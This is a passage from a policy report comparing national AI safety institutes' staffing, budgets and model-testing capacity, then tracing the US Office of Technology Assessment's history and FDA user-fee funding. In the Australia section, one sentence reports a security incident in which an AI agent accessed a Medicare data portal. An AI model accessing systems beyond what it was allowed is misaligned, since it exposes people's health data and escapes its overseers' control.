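Japan's institute had been working with ¥380 million (about $2.5 million) from one supplementary budget. The next supplementary budget set aside ¥8.8 billion, about 23 times as much and roughly six times the US center's annual appropriation. Some of that money pays for contracted research on robots. In December 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi asked for a staff of 200, to match Britain's. The Cabinet Office's roadmap plans slower growth, to 60 people in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028.

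Staff numbers have been slow to follow. That December, a draft national plan called for the institute to double "immediately" from roughly 30 people, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety*, but four months later it had 31. The Cabinet Office was asking other ministries to lend 13 officials, five of them for work on guidelines and certification and only three for security. They would return after one or two years with what they had learned, which may help the ministries more than the institute. The institute is hiring researchers separately.

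Japan has plenty of public compute, but its AI safety institute had no dedicated system for testing. Prabhakar and colleagues note that Japan's ABCI 3.0 supercomputer, with 6,128 advanced Nvidia chips, opened to users in January 2025. One of the institute's five partner organizations runs the machine. The institute also has little legal backing, because Japan's 2025 AI law relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, without penalties for companies.

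In October 2025 the institute signed a memorandum with Anthropic on sharing evaluation methods, building tools and exchanging views. The main terms do not mention access to unreleased models. The national plan of July 2026 (Cabinet Office, 2026) promises "proactive evaluation of highly capable frontier AI", which would be a new kind of work for the institute.

### South Korea

South Korea opened its institute nine months after Japan and planned a similar size, but chose a different kind of host, the state electronics and telecommunications laboratory ETRI. ETRI initially lent the institute eight people. The institute was to have 18 staff by January 2025 and eventually about 30, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. Its budget, compute and current headcount are unclear.

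Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026) reports that South Korea's institute had evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models by August 2026, or about two a month. Japan's institute mostly wrote guides, although it was older and about as large as South Korea planned to make its own. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the Korean institute's host, ETRI, could supply engineers who already worked for a single employer, while Japan's secretariat had to coordinate 12 ministries and agencies and ask them for officials. The number of models evaluated is a poor measure of how thorough the testing was, however, because a quick automated benchmark counts as much as weeks of red-teaming.

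All 42 evaluations came after the models' release. The science ministry told Money Today that South Korea leads in publishing evaluations of commercial models, citing for example the institute's results for Kanana, a model from the Korean company Kakao. The ministry counted only two from Britain, both joint projects with the United States. That count is too low, since the UK institute published its own findings on Anthropic's Mythos in April.

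South Korea's institute also has a legal basis, which Britain's does not. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, a month after the institute opened, and the act took effect in January 2026. According to the OECD, it merged 19 bills and provides for an AI safety institute and a national AI committee. Developers of the largest models must assess and reduce the risks from those models, and the science ministry can investigate companies and order corrections. But the maximum fine is ₩30 million, about $20,000, a tiny fraction of what the EU can impose, and the government promised at least a year without fines.

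The act makes the institute harder to close but does not give it early access to models, so its testers still see a new model no earlier than the public does. Money Today found no legal or institutional channel through which South Korea could inspect a model before release, and the ministry did not say whether it would create one. The lack of early access may partly reflect how the institute sees its job. Kim Myung-joo, its first director, said at the launch that it was not a regulator and would not hinder Korean companies expanding abroad. On the same day, 24 companies, universities and research bodies signed up to work with it, according to Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub*.

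### Singapore and Canada

Singapore gave the role of AI safety institute to an existing research center in May 2024, so it did not have to recruit a team from nothing. The Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University had opened in 2022 with S$50 million (about $37 million) for research on trustworthy technology. The money covers more than AI testing, so it overstates the institute's budget. Singapore has also committed S$270 million to its national supercomputing center and related training, Prabhakar and colleagues report, but its main rules for AI companies are voluntary. The institute's first published test results came from joint exercises with other countries.

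Canada announced its institute in the April 2024 budget and launched it that November. The institute received C$50 million over five years, or C$10 million (about US$7 million) a year, less than the US center receives. It is part of the innovation department, but much of its research happens elsewhere. CIFAR, a Canadian research organization, funds university researchers, and the National Research Council carries out projects that the government chooses. No law gives the institute access to companies' models.

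In July 2025 the Canadian and UK institutes announced the Alignment Project, a research fund of about $20 million. Canada can support good long-term research this way, partly because it has some of the world's leading AI scientists. But a professor with a three-year grant has no duty to set that research aside and test a new model at short notice.

### India, France and China

India's institute, announced in January 2025, is a hub at the IT ministry that assigns projects to universities and other research bodies. No statute created it. Much of its early work was on tools to address problems such as bias and deepfakes.

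France launched INESIA the same month without creating a new legal body. INESIA coordinates the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national measurement laboratory and a government data science team. Like Japan's institute, it relies on staff from other organizations, but it has only four members, all technical.

China's main counterpart to an AI safety institute is an association of universities, laboratories and state research institutes, launched in February 2025. One participant, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, helped lead a comparison of 24 countries. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) found that most of them were relatively well prepared in institutions and organization but weaker in technical safety and evaluation. Fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.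 The comparison relies on public information, so it could miss classified work, but it fits well with Japan's experience, which shows that a government can open an institute in two months and still be unable to test a model two years later.

### Speed, depth and who runs the tests

The Japanese plan sorts foreign institutes by three strategies. Britain and the United States build evaluation skill inside the government, the EU and France work through law and market rules, and Singapore, Canada and South Korea rely on open-source tools and research communities. Japan hopes to combine the best of all three, though its institute has only 31 people.

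Who employs the testers probably matters more than the strategy. A coordinating secretariat can open quickly because its members already exist, but its director cannot order another ministry's engineer to spend a month on a test. A university network has deeper expertise than most governments could hire, but academics choose many of their own topics, and few have the security clearance for work on weapons. A unit inside a ministry or research agency can assign its staff to an urgent test. South Korea's unit began with engineers because its host already employed them, but a ministry without a laboratory has to recruit them first.

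Of the eight, South Korea's institute is the clearest example of one that regularly runs its own model tests. Singapore's has tested models mainly with partners, and Japan's mostly wrote guidance until at least the spring of 2026. Canada's and India's have focused more on research.

None of the eight appears to have tested a leading American model before its release. The Star reported that, outside the United States, only the UK institute received Mythos for safety testing. An institute that only writes guidance cannot warn its government about a dangerous new model, though guidance can still be useful, especially in a country whose companies mostly build products on foreign models.

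### The international network

In November 2024 the United States brought ten members together in San Francisco as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The members were the US, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the UK. Neither China nor India belongs to it.

A country can join the International Network of AI Safety Institutes without having an institute. Australia joined a year before it announced one. Kenya is a member, although Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) found in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* that no African country had a dedicated AI safety institute or office.

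At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name leaves out "safety", as the US center's name had since June. Britain now coordinates the network, and the United States remains a member despite the upheaval at its own center. The network has so far survived the loss of American leadership, probably because it costs little and Britain was willing to organize it.

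The joint tests are mostly a way to improve testing methods. In the first, in late 2024, American, British and Singaporean teams tested the same Meta model and found that small differences in procedure could change the results. The second covered ten languages, including Japanese, Korean and Swahili, and examined how far testers could trust one AI model to grade another's answers. The third tested AI agents for fraud, hacking and leaks of sensitive information. The members published reports on the second and third tests at a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025.

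These exercises especially help small institutes, few of which could write and check tests in ten languages on their own. They do not give members early access to anything, and agreeing on procedures takes months. In February 2026 the network also published a document on what its members agree on about evaluation and which questions remain open.

Some institutes cooperate in pairs. Japan and South Korea held their first joint technical workshop in October 2026, with 30 participants over two days, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The Korean side presented its methods for red-teaming models that handle images and sound as well as text. The two institutes took almost two years to arrange the workshop, although both governments already belonged to the network.

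### What Australia could borrow

A country that starts late can copy what worked elsewhere. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that Britain often helped other countries set up their institutes. Australia had an especially good chance to learn from Britain. Jade Leung of the UK institute traveled there in 2025 to meet government leaders. Olivia Shen, a University of Sydney researcher who helped organize the visit, told The New York Times that the British institute had become a template for others. Australia could also download Inspect, the UK institute's testing software, for free.

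Australia's slowest step was the political decision to create an institute. It signed a statement supporting cooperation between AI safety institutes at the Seoul summit in May 2024, but did not announce its own for another 18 months. British advice may have influenced the decision or the institute's design, but it did not make the decision quick.

Setting up the institute also involved work that no foreign partner could do. An internal plan from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026), released under freedom of information law, starts with a project board, a budget and support from human resources and IT. The department then had to hire technical staff, buy IT systems and set up testing. Inspect could save months on testing, but only once the department has staff to use it.

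The institute's budget limits how many people it can employ. It has A$29.9 million over four years, including A$3.5 million in the first financial year, according to AAP's *AI on a budget*. That averages A$7.5 million a year, about a sixteenth of AAP's figure of A$120 million for the UK institute. At IFP's estimate of American staff costs, the remaining A$26.4 million would pay for fewer than 20 people in each of the last three years, though Australian salaries may be lower.

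The institute's staff will have a broad job. *AI safety science*, the institute's official page on the Department of Industry, Science and Resources website, lists monitoring how AI affects families, communities and businesses as part of its work. Kate Conroy, who leads the institute, has said that it will address both immediate harms to Australians and the risks of frontier models. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research center on automated decision-making, questioned whether the money was enough for this work. Public compute is also unlikely to make up for the small budget. In International Business Times' *Australia Lags Behind UK and Canada on Sovereign AI Capability* (2026), technology policy experts warn about limited investment in domestic supercomputers and reliance on foreign cloud companies.

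There is little sign so far that borrowing has made Australia faster. Britain began testing models before release about ten months after announcing its Taskforce. Nine months after Australia's announcement, South Korea's science ministry said that Australia had not published any evaluation of a commercial model. The ministry's count is unreliable, as its figure for Britain shows, and Australia could have run tests privately. Britain also spent far more in its first year, so a slow start in Australia would not prove that the advice was useless. The advice may still have helped the institute avoid mistakes.

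Borrowed staff can help if they are engineers and stay long enough, as those from ETRI seem to have done in South Korea. A visiting British official can advise ministers on whom to hire, but does not increase the number of testers.

Access to unreleased models is the hardest part of technical capacity for one government to borrow from another. Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models* reports that Britain's AI minister confirmed in October 2026 that the country would keep its early access to American models. The UK institute can share its tests with Australia, but it has no right to pass on an unreleased model.

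Australia may get binding powers sooner than Britain. In July 2026 it announced a government AI office to coordinate regulation. In November it proposed an AI safety regulator after a security incident in which an AI agent accessed a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. The proposal came about a year after ministers announced its AI safety institute. Britain could advise on the regulator's design, but it has no frontier AI regulator of its own for Australia to copy.

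## The US Office of Technology Assessment, 1972 to 1995, and attempts to replace it

Congress created the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to explain new technology to lawmakers. It lasted 23 years, much longer than the AI institutes have existed. OTA became more skilled and better known over that time, but a new majority in Congress still stopped funding it in 1995. Its main replacement took more than 25 years to reach a similar size.

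OTA advised Congress and did not test products or regulate companies. The act that created it barred it from running laboratories or test facilities. Its history is useful evidence about staff, reputation and funding, but provides almost no evidence about compute or access to companies' models.

### Why Congress wanted its own experts

In the 1960s Congress had to vote on a moon program, supersonic airliners and missile defenses with very little technical advice of its own. Many of the experts who testified worked for the president's agencies or hoped to receive the money Congress was voting on. Kunkle (1995) argues in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* that Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) more because it wanted advice independent of the president than because it was worried about technology itself.

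Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut Democrat who chaired a House science subcommittee, first wanted early warning of technology's harmful side effects, especially on the environment. Critics in industry called this "technology harassment", so he and his allies began to stress the value of information instead. Charles Mosher, an Ohio Republican, told the House that its members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies". Opponents replied that the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, could hire a few experts and do the job more cheaply, an argument that was made again in 1995.

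The House passed the bill in February 1972 by 256 votes to 118, with Republicans almost evenly split. President Nixon signed it that October.

The original bill would have let the president appoint some of OTA's governing board. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, calculated that the president would influence seven of its 11 votes, and the House agreed to limit the board to members of Congress. The final board had six senators and six representatives, each group split evenly between the parties, so neither party could outvote the other. The chair alternated between the chambers. The board appointed the director, decided which studies could go ahead and reviewed every report before release.

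### From the act to useful work

OTA started slowly because its funding came late. The board first met in April 1973, but the first money did not arrive until November, 13 months after the act, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996). Work began in January 1974 with Daddario as director, and that August OTA published one of its first reports, on materials policy. The report came out 22 months after the act, but only about nine months after the first money arrived.

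OTA reached its full size in about three years. Its staff grew from 42 in fiscal 1974 to 151 in fiscal 1977, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. Congress then capped the number of permanent employees at 130 and later raised the limit slightly. The reported staff stayed between 123 and 143 until 1991.

OTA's reputation took longer to build. In late 1975 the departing chairman of its advisory council said he was dissatisfied with OTA's accomplishments, and a House commission reported in 1976 that it was falling "substantially short" of expectations. The New Atlantis' *Science and Congress* traces part of the trouble to the board, some of whose members had placed their own aides on OTA's staff. In May 1977 Daddario abruptly resigned. A Republican then left the board, complaining that its chairman, Senator Edward Kennedy, had made it a "one-man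 operation". Press reports claimed that Kennedy had forced Daddario out to make room for an aide. Both men denied it, but the story reinforced many conservatives' existing suspicions.

The next director, Russell Peterson, a chemist and former Republican governor of Delaware, insisted on the power to hire and fire. When a senator threatened to halve OTA's budget if he removed the board's aides, Peterson said he would rather have half the budget and a credible organization. He ended the patronage and gave OTA an independent staff. He also drew up an ambitious list of long-term topics, which angered at least one board member. He left in early 1979 after less than 18 months.

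Kunkle is more critical of Peterson and believes that Peterson's push for autonomy nearly got OTA abolished. The two accounts are compatible, because OTA needed both a staff that did not owe their jobs to senators and senators who wanted its reports. John Gibbons, a physicist who ran OTA for 14 years from 1979, kept the independent staff and surveyed congressional committees each year about what they needed. Under him, OTA became known for careful and balanced work.

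OTA therefore took at least five years from its opening to earn a good reputation, without growing beyond its 1977 size. This supports the view that an agency can gain skill without adding staff. But time alone did not fix the patronage, and OTA's budget also roughly quadrupled between 1974 and 1992, after adjusting for inflation.

### How OTA made an assessment

An assessment usually began with a request from the chair of a congressional committee, supported by the committee's senior member from the other party. If the board approved, a small team of staff from different disciplines took on the study and set up an advisory panel of people with conflicting interests in the subject. For a study of drug-development costs, the panel included company officials, activists and economists.

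The team then reviewed existing research, held workshops and hired contractors for specialist work. Outside reviewers criticized the draft, and the board examined the final version. The process took one to two years and typically cost about half a million dollars.

The finished report set out several policy options and their likely effects without recommending one. This frustrated some lawmakers, but it let people who disagreed about policy use the same report. For example, both sides in the debate over the North American Free Trade Agreement cited OTA's work.

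Graves and Schuman (2019), in *Fact Sheet*, consider OTA's informal help to congressional staff at least as important as its reports. A committee aide could call someone who had just spent 18 months on a subject and knew the leading experts in it.

OTA counted 755 reports over its lifetime, which most later accounts round to 750. The total includes background papers and case studies, and only a few hundred of the reports were book-length assessments. In 1994, OTA produced 51 reports and testified 38 times, according to the American Institute of Physics's *Pessimistic Outlook for Office of Technology Assessment* (1995).

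### The polygraph report

OTA's study of lie detectors is one of the clearest cases of its work affecting a law. In 1983, a congressional committee asked whether polygraph tests worked. OTA assessed the published research rather than running its own experiments. It found that polygraphs detected deception better than chance in criminal investigations, though with significant error rates, and that there was no scientific support for using them to screen personnel.

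In 1988 Congress passed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act, which stops most private employers from using polygraph tests to screen staff. The New Atlantis says that Congress based the act "in no small part" on OTA's findings. This is plausible, since both the findings and the act single out screening. But the act came five years after the findings, and unions and civil liberties groups had their own reasons to want a ban. The act also exempted government agencies, although OTA's doubts applied to their security screening too. OTA's findings probably strengthened the case for the law but did not determine its contents.

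### Reconciling the staff figures

Accounts of OTA's size range from 143 to more than 200 people. The lower figure is the limit Congress set on permanent employees from fiscal 1985 to fiscal 1995. OTA reported 143 staff every year until 1991, then 193 in 1992 and 210 in 1993.

OTA almost certainly did not hire 50 people in a year, because its staffing limit had not changed. The Congressional Research Service suggests that OTA began to include contractors in its total. The figure of 190 employees in AIP's *On the Edge* (1995) and the common estimate of about 200 probably include them too. The number of permanent specialists varied much less than the published totals.

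### The 1995 closure

Republicans won both chambers of Congress in November 1994 after promising to shrink the government. In December, Senate Republicans voted to recommend abolishing OTA. Connie Mack of Florida, who had helped write the recommendation, became chairman of the Senate subcommittee that controlled OTA's budget. The budget for fiscal 1995 was $21.97 million, reduced to $21.3 million mid-year.

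A House subcommittee voted to eliminate OTA on 8 June 1995. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican who chaired OTA's board, proposed keeping a smaller version inside the Library of Congress for $15 million. House rules required him to take the money from another part of the bill. He took it from the Library, and the Library's head then lobbied against the plan.

On 21 June the House adopted Houghton's wording by 228 votes to 201, and more than 20 Republicans must have voted for it. A second vote, normally a formality, was needed to put the money into the bill. Republican leaders told their members to oppose it, and it failed by 213 to 214, according to AIP. The presiding officer closed the vote while two supporters were running down the aisle, which caused an uproar in the chamber. The Congressional Record (1995) shows that the leaders agreed to hold the vote again, and Houghton won comfortably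 the next day.

In the Senate, however, the Appropriations Committee rejected a plan to save OTA by taking 1% from the other congressional support agencies, and the full Senate set aside a similar amendment. Negotiators from the two chambers then tied in a vote on a last proposal to fund OTA, so it failed.

OTA closed on 29 September 1995, the last working day of the fiscal year. A team of 17 stayed on for a few months to archive its work. President Clinton vetoed the spending bill for unrelated reasons, but Congress passed the same text again and it became law that November.

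In its final fiscal year OTA completed 61 reports and background papers, more than in any earlier year. Staff had rushed to finish nearly everything that committees had requested, sometimes by narrowing a study. The number of publications is therefore a poor measure of OTA's capacity in the year it closed.

### Why OTA closed

Saving money explains only part of the decision. OTA cost less than 1% of the $2.4 billion legislative budget, but closing it would provide 11% of the $200 million that Senate leaders wanted to cut from that budget. Houghton's plan would have saved about $7 million and eliminated 50 jobs. The leaders still fought for complete abolition, which suggests that the closure mattered to them as a symbol. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, said that OTA did "good work and useful work" but that closing it would make it far easier to cut other parts of government.

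Ron Packard, the California Republican who wrote the House bill, argued that other agencies already did OTA's work. The other bodies covered some of the same subjects but mostly produced different kinds of work. The Congressional Research Service mostly answered questions within days or weeks, and the General Accounting Office mostly examined existing programs. The National Academies, the country's leading scientific advisers, usually sought a consensus recommendation.

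After OTA closed, the number of studies that Congress requested from the National Academies more than doubled, from about 22 per two-year Congress to 59 in 1997 and 1998. This suggests that OTA had been meeting a need that other bodies were not. The number fell back to the old level by 2002, which is harder to interpret. Congress may have found the Academies too slow, or it may have decided that it could manage with less advice.

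The complaint that OTA was slow was fair. Each House of Representatives lasts two years, so a report that took 18 months or more could arrive after the debate it was meant to inform. Robert Walker, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, praised OTA's work but said it was out of step with the pace of Congress. OTA's defenders answered that subjects such as nuclear waste come back year after year. Slowness was a reason to reform OTA rather than close it, and National Academies studies also took about 18 months, often after six to nine months of contract negotiations.

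Many Republicans also believed OTA was biased. Their main evidence was its work on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles. In 1984 a physicist working for OTA under contract wrote that the chance of a working shield was too remote to guide national policy. The paper had not gone through OTA's usual advisory panel. Two fuller reports followed, and the second, in 1988, was also very pessimistic.

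Resentment over missile defense probably lost OTA some votes, but it cannot explain the timing, since Republicans controlled the Senate in 1984 and did not close OTA. In 1995 its defenders included the Republican senators Orrin Hatch, Charles Grassley and Ted Stevens, while Harry Reid, a Democratic senator, was among its critics. Curt Weldon, a Republican who supported missile defense, told the House that OTA's studies had helped justify adding $800 million to missile-defense programs. However, The New Atlantis reports that leading Republicans rarely admitted in public how liberal they thought OTA was, so their speeches may understate how much that view mattered.

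OTA was vulnerable because it lacked allies, and Congressional Quarterly called it "an easy kill". The office worked mainly for committee chairs, and the many new members elected in 1992 and 1994 hardly knew it. No industry or group of voters depended on it.

The most convincing explanation is that a new majority wanted to show that it could abolish something, and OTA was small and had few supporters. Chance also mattered, since one more vote among the negotiators could have kept OTA open. Its 21 years of work had earned it strong support from the people who knew it best, including Republicans on its board, but there were too few of them.

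### A law without money

Congress never repealed the 1972 act, which still gives OTA a mission and powers and provides for a board, but the office has no staff. To revive it, Congress would have to provide money and appoint the board, which would then choose a director. If the bill to write the US center into law passed, Congress could still stop funding the center and leave it without staff, as it did with OTA.

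Supporters have tried many times to bring OTA back.

| Year | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 and 2003 | Bills by Rush Holt for $20 million a year | No vote |
| 2007 | Bill by Senator Chuck Hagel for $25 million a year | No vote |
| 2011 and 2014 | Amendments by Holt for $2.5 million | Defeated |
| 2016 | Amendment by Mark Takano for $2.5 million | Defeated, 179 to 223 |
| 2017 and 2018 | Further amendments by Takano | Defeated |
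| 2019 | $6 million in the House spending bill | Dropped from the final act |
| 2019 | Bills by Takano and Senator Thom Tillis to rename and reform OTA | No action by April 2020 |

The proposal to restore OTA with $6 million came closest to succeeding, though it would have paid for only a small office. The Senate had not included the money, and negotiators instead gave an extra $40 million to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), known as the General Accounting Office until 2004. Only part of that $40 million was for science staff, according to Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* (2020). In March 2020 the House passed a resolution on modernizing Congress that left out a committee's recommendation to restore OTA.

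By then, OTA's long absence had become an argument against reviving it. Congress had asked the National Academy of Public Administration to study congressional need for scientific advice, but the Academy did not evaluate restoring OTA. Michael McCord, a member of the study's panel, said Congress had chosen for 25 years not to restore the office, and questioned whether support for a new one would last.

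Congress can revive an agency long after defunding it. In 1995 it also stopped funding the Administrative Conference, a small body that advises on government procedure, and it restored funding in 2009, starting with $1.5 million. The Conference cost much less than OTA, though, and its subject was less likely to anger either party.

### GAO's slow start

GAO published its first technology assessment in November 2002, seven years after OTA closed. Congress had told it to spend up to $500,000 on a pilot project, and three senators asked for a study of border control. GAO examined biometrics, such as fingerprint and face recognition, with advice from 35 outside experts.

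For most of the next two decades, Congress gave this work low priority. GAO published one assessment in 2004 and one in 2005, then none until 2010. Congress provided $2.5 million for the work in 2008, but gave GAO no further direction on it for fiscal 2011 through 2014. By April 2020 GAO had published 16 assessments in more than 17 years, compared with the 26 that OTA completed in its last year, not counting background papers.

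In January 2019, after Congress asked for a more prominent office, GAO created its Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team. The team began with 49 people and had 116 in 2021. GAO (2022) expected it to reach 149 by September 2022 and 165 in 2023.

The earlier delay resulted mostly from Congress's priorities. If a shortage of experts had been the main obstacle, the team could hardly have more than doubled in about two years.

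### How much GAO replaced

If GAO met its 2022 target, its team passed OTA's limit of 143 permanent staff 27 years after OTA closed. Even at that size, the team would not necessarily produce as many assessments as OTA did, because it also audits federal science programs, writes guides on estimating costs and runs a laboratory for new auditing tools.

According to GAO, the team had published 32 technology assessments and 53 two-page explainers by March 2025, and had given Congress more than 90 technical consultations in 2024. If all 32 assessments date from 2019 or later, the team produced about five a year, compared with 20 to 30 reports a year from OTA once it was mature. The comparison is rough because the reports differ in length and depth.

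GAO has come closer to OTA in other ways. Critics once complained that GAO's reports offered few policy options, but its technology assessments now include them. The consultations resemble the informal help that OTA's staff gave to committees. The two-page explainers partly address the old complaint about slowness, since a member of Congress can read one before a vote. GAO's chief scientist, Tim Persons, says the team has also built policy simulators and experimental prototypes, some of them using AI. OTA did not do that kind of technical work.

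The main thing the Government Accountability Office (GAO) lacks as a replacement is OTA's board, which had equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats. The board gave both parties a say in which studies went ahead, and it gave OTA a dozen members of Congress who knew its work well. GAO is also an auditor by tradition, which McCord and others see as a poor fit for work on technologies that barely exist yet. As of 2020, no statute specifically authorized GAO's technology assessments. Congress had encouraged them through the reports that accompany spending bills, which later members can easily change.

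Only part of OTA's knowledge survived its closure. About 50 of its former staff went to work for the National Academies, and its reports remained available on CD-ROM and online. When someone mailed anthrax to Congress in 2001, members looked up OTA's 1993 reports on weapons of mass destruction. But old reports were no help when a committee had questions about technology invented after they were written. GAO had to build most of its team from new recruits.

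That team now depends on an agency that is shrinking. GAO asked for 15% more money for fiscal 2026, partly to restore depleted staffing, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Wants 15% Budget Jump for Staff, Adds Fraud, Cyber Work*. The figures in GAO's fiscal 2027 request imply that Congress kept its budget almost flat, at about $812 million. Even with the 5.9% increase in that request, GAO would have 10.2% fewer staff than at the end of fiscal 2024. It is unclear how many of those losses have been on the science team.

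## Two regulators paid for by industry fees: the US drug regulator and Ofcom

Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment by leaving its funding out of one annual spending bill. A regulator can also charge fees to the firms it oversees, and that income may continue whoever wins the next election. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged drug companies fees since 1992, and its drug-review staff has grown about fourfold. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, used public money to hire more than 300 people for online safety before Parliament had passed the law, and planned to recover the cost from internet companies later. Both regulators grew fairly steadily while they had funding. But in 2025 the US government dismissed thousands of FDA staff even though the agency was still collecting fees.

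### The bargain of 1992

Between 1980 and 1992 the FDA took about two and a half years on average to review and approve a new drug, according to an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. AIDS activists and other patient groups wanted faster decisions, and so did drug companies, which lost sales with each month of delay. According to BIO (2026), the biotechnology industry's trade association, the industry agreed to pay fees on the condition that they were reasonable, that all the money went into improving drug review, and that the FDA committed to long-term reform with target times. Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in 1992.

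At first, companies paid a fee with each application, plus yearly charges for each factory and for each drug without a generic competitor. There are now two fees. The FDA aims to raise 20% of the money from applications and 80% from an annual charge on each approved product, according to its *Financial Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025. A full application cost about $4.3 million that year. The FDA pools the money, so a company does not pay for its own review.

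In return, the FDA promised to answer 90% of applications by a deadline. It has six months for a "priority" drug, meaning one that would significantly improve on existing treatments. It had 12 months for a standard drug until 1997, when the first renewal of the act brought a 10-month target. The deadlines appear in a letter to Congress rather than in the act, and the FDA agrees on them with the industry after consulting patients and consumers. The FDA promised only an answer, so it can meet a deadline by sending the company a list of problems.

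The act expires every five years. Congress has renewed it six times, and the current version runs until September 2027. Each renewal lets Congress repair faults in the scheme, but it also puts the fee income at risk. Before one renewal, the FDA planned to send layoff notices in early September if Congress had not acted, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA User Fees*. President Biden signed the 2022 renewal on the last day of the fiscal year, and the FDA had to draw on its reserves and plead with companies to pay promptly, as Pink Sheet's *US FDA Collects ‘Majority’ Of PDUFA Program Fees After Payment Plea* reports.

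Congress also wanted to keep itself and later Congresses from using the fees to replace the FDA's public funding. The FDA may therefore collect and spend fees only if public spending stays above two minimums, which rise each year from a 1997 base.

| Minimum for fiscal 2025 | Required | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Congress's appropriation for FDA salaries and expenses | $1.59 billion | $3.52 billion |
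| FDA spending on drug review from public money | $288 million | $399 million |

Congress must also specify the fee amount in each year's appropriations act, so the fees still depend partly on the annual budget. When the government shut down in October 2025, the FDA could keep reviewing drugs with fees left over from earlier years, but it could not accept new applications that required a fee.

### Reviewers and review times

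| Measure | At the start | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Drug-review staff, full-time equivalent | 1,277 in 1992 | 2,346 in 2000 |
| Median approval time, standard drugs | 27 months in 1993 | 14 months in 2001 |
| Median approval time, priority drugs | 21 months in 1993 | 6 months in 2001 |
| Share of review spending that came from fees | 7% in 1993 | About 50% in 2001 |

These figures come from GAO's *Food And Drug Administration* (2002). Companies had submitted most of the drugs approved in 1993 before the fees began, so 1993 is a reasonable baseline. The review staff kept growing, to 2,503 in 2004, according to the FDA's white paper *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)*, and to 5,153 in fiscal 2025, when fees paid for about 77% of review spending. Some of the extra staff do work that the original fees did not cover, such as monitoring a drug's safety after approval.

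The fees do not fully explain the faster reviews, because the review staff had already been growing quickly for about five years before the act, after Congress gave the FDA more public money (Outsourcing-Pharma, *PDUFA ''has no impact on approval times''*, 2003). The article describes a study of 843 applications from 1977 to 2000, in which Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) found that review times fell by 3.3 months for every 100 additional staff, and that the amount of money mattered much more than its source.

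That rate cannot hold for long. The FDA added 1,069 reviewers between 1992 and 2000. At 3.3 months saved per hundred reviewers, that would have cut review times by 35 months, more than the entire 27 months a standard drug took in 1993. Either later hires helped less than earlier ones, or the study counted a narrower group of staff. The finding still matters for other regulators because it suggests that the FDA could have reached much the same speed with taxpayers' money. The advantage of fees is that they have lasted. Congress might have funded another thousand reviewers in 1993, but it is unlikely to have kept paying for them through every budget fight since.

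Median approval times for standard drugs with entirely new ingredients fell to 13 months in 1998, then rose to 20 months by 2000. Biologics, medicines made from living cells or organisms, took 15 months in 1993 and 22 in 2001. Approvals slowed partly because more applications needed a second or third round of review. The share of successful standard applications that the FDA approved in the first round fell from 54% in 1998 to 37% in 2001. Reviewers short of time could meet the deadline by sending the company a letter listing unresolved questions, which started a new round. The FDA now does better, with 68% of standard applications from fiscal 2024 approved in the first round, according to preliminary figures.

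### What other parts of the FDA lost

The FDA as a whole did not grow in the 1990s. Its drug-review staff increased by 1,069, but its staff for everything else, including food and medical devices, fell from 7,736 to 6,571. The FDA reported that it inspected device manufacturers less often and did not routinely inspect makers of lower-risk devices.

GAO traces part of this decline to the spending minimum. The FDA could not tell exactly how much public money it had spent on drug review until the end of the year, and missing the minimum would have forced it to lay off reviewers. It therefore overspent to be safe, usually by 3% to 10% and in 1996 by 23%. From 1994 to 2001 it also had to find about $250 million for pay raises that Congress had ordered but not funded, and it took much of this from work that the fees did not protect. In 2002 Congress relaxed the minimum slightly. An AI regulator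 that charged fees for testing frontier models could have the same problem if it also had to use public money for other work, such as studying AI's effects on schools or elections.

The FDA also struggled to keep staff despite its reliable funding. From 1998 to 2000 it lost 14.1% of its mathematical statisticians a year, compared with 7.3% across the federal government and 3.7% at the National Institutes of Health. If two teams hire the same number of people each year, one that loses 14.1% a year levels off at about half the size of one that loses 7.3%. The FDA lost 10.5% of its medical officers a year. FDA officials blamed higher salaries in the drug industry, and GAO thought the heavier workload under the fee program may have contributed. The FDA gave about 250 reviewers retention pay of up to 10% of their salaries. Reviewers also skipped training to meet deadlines. Biologics reviewers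 averaged about 12 days a year of training and professional development, though the FDA recommended 20.

### Do the deadlines make drugs less safe?

Daniel Carpenter, the Harvard political scientist who led the 2003 study, has since examined whether the deadlines harm patients. *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The paper counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if it left the market or received a "black box" warning, the strongest warning on a US drug label. It originally reported such problems in 14% of the near-deadline drugs and 3% of the others.

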